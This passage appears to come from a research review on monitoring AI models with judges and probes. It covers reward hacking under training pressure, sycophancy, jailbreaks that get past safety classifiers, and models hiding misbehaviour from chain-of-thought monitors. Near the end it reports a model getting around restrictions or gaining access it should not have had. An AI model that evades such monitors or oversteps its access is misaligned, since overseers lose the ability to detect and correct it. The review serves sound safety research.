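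Before training, two of the judges in the coding setting, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, were both about 85% accurate and caught 67% of the hacks. Yet the models trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained under Qwen3 235B. In general, the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although the researchers tested only four. Letting a judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. All the judges had the same general prompt, so these results don't show whether a specific prompt would have held up better.

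The probe for invented facts in biographies had a recall of 68% on its own dataset but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during training. Text guards can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports 91% accuracy on a public set of prompts and 24% on newly written ones.

Wong and colleagues made the monitors more effective by lowering the thresholds, using easier problems and choosing a more capable judge. With probes, they left flagged responses out of training instead of penalising them, which prevented the shift in internal states but did not always prevent hacking. In medical chat, the improved probe and the improved judge each reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography setting, the judge eliminated the hacking, while the probe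 reduced it by only about 9 percentage points.

Light, infrequent penalties failed to suppress hacking. Penalties that dominated the reward suppressed more of it but produced larger shifts away from the probes. At the heaviest setting, where the penalty grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers.

### Probes that change with the model

Another way to protect a probe is to keep refitting it as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used broad probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the only training signal. When the harmfulness probes stayed fixed, the models scored better on them but kept giving harmful answers. Refitting the probes after each update, using the same labelled examples but the model's current activations, greatly reduced harmful answers.

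For each target, the researchers compared a single boundary with a set of sixteen, where crossing any one counted as a detection. The two designs were about equally good at detecting harmfulness on the original models. In training, refitting a single dishonesty probe raised the share of honest answers under pressure from 47% to 63%, while refitting sixteen linear boundaries raised it to 75%. The size of this gap is uncertain because the test had only 100 prompts and the researchers also used it to select the best version of each model.

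The sixteen boundaries work somewhat like sixteen narrow detectors that share one broad label, because the fitting process assigns each part of a dishonest reply to one boundary. Nobody decided in advance which kind of dishonesty each boundary should catch. A broad target may therefore hold up better if the monitor has several ways of recognising it.

New linear probes still detected both properties after training, with AUCs of 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty and 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, close to the original values. However, the models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused outright and often changed the subject or produced broken text, so a better probe score did not always mean a useful answer. Refitting a probe for one specific loophole would show whether refitting prevents the shift on new runs, but neither this work nor that of Wong and colleagues did this.

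### Users seeking forbidden help

Narrow monitors have the best results against users trying to get past them. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built to stop a model from helping with weapons. That count is too small to rank the system reliably above their earlier designs. At the exchange classifier's rate, we would expect about 1.8 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and would see one or none nearly half the time. Judging replies in context helped, as did having the probe read all of the model's layers instead of only some. No monitor for harm in general was tested against the same attackers for comparison.

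Other narrow monitors, such as Google DeepMind's cyber probe, have done less well. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Anthropic's later work also makes the weapons result look less reassuring. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the strongest known attack on deployed classifiers got past them almost every time and barely reduced the quality of the model's answers. Across 28 jailbreaks, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. An operator therefore can't assume that a successful attack will also make the model less useful to the attacker.

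The closest thing to evidence for broad monitors is *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), which compared five specialised products with general language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The best specialised product, Nvidia's NeMo, caught 80–86% but flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

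This favours the general question, but the comparison varied more than the breadth of the target. GPT-4 was much more capable than the models behind most of the products, and NeMo used a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. Some products were designed to recognise jailbreaks, so a plainly worded harmful question was outside their target. Mariaccia and colleagues tested only single prompts, and all the systems are now old. Their results are better evidence that a capable monitor can detect unfamiliar disguises than that a broad one can.

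### A model that tries to avoid detection

Evidence on the third kind of pressure comes mainly from tests of whether a model could hide misbehaviour if it tried. Van Deventer and colleagues describe earlier work in which models easily followed instructions about what to write in their final answers but largely failed to follow such instructions in their reasoning. This suggests that models have limited control over what chain-of-thought monitors read, which is reassuring for monitors with either broad or narrow prompts.

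Newer models may have more control over their reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

Training can also make reasoning more informative to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training that targeted a model's least informative reasoning worked better than training that aimed to improve the average, even when success was measured by the average. Targeting the least informative cases also makes sense if a model might look for them.

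The sabotage tests in *Telling FIBS* used probes trained on many kinds of falsehood and did not compare them with narrowly trained probes. The tests of control over reasoning did not vary the monitor's target either.

In actual use, attempts to evade monitors seem rare. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5 and found no attempts to evade oversight. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model tried to get around restrictions or gain access it should not have had. It did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. But these figures include only what the monitoring detected.
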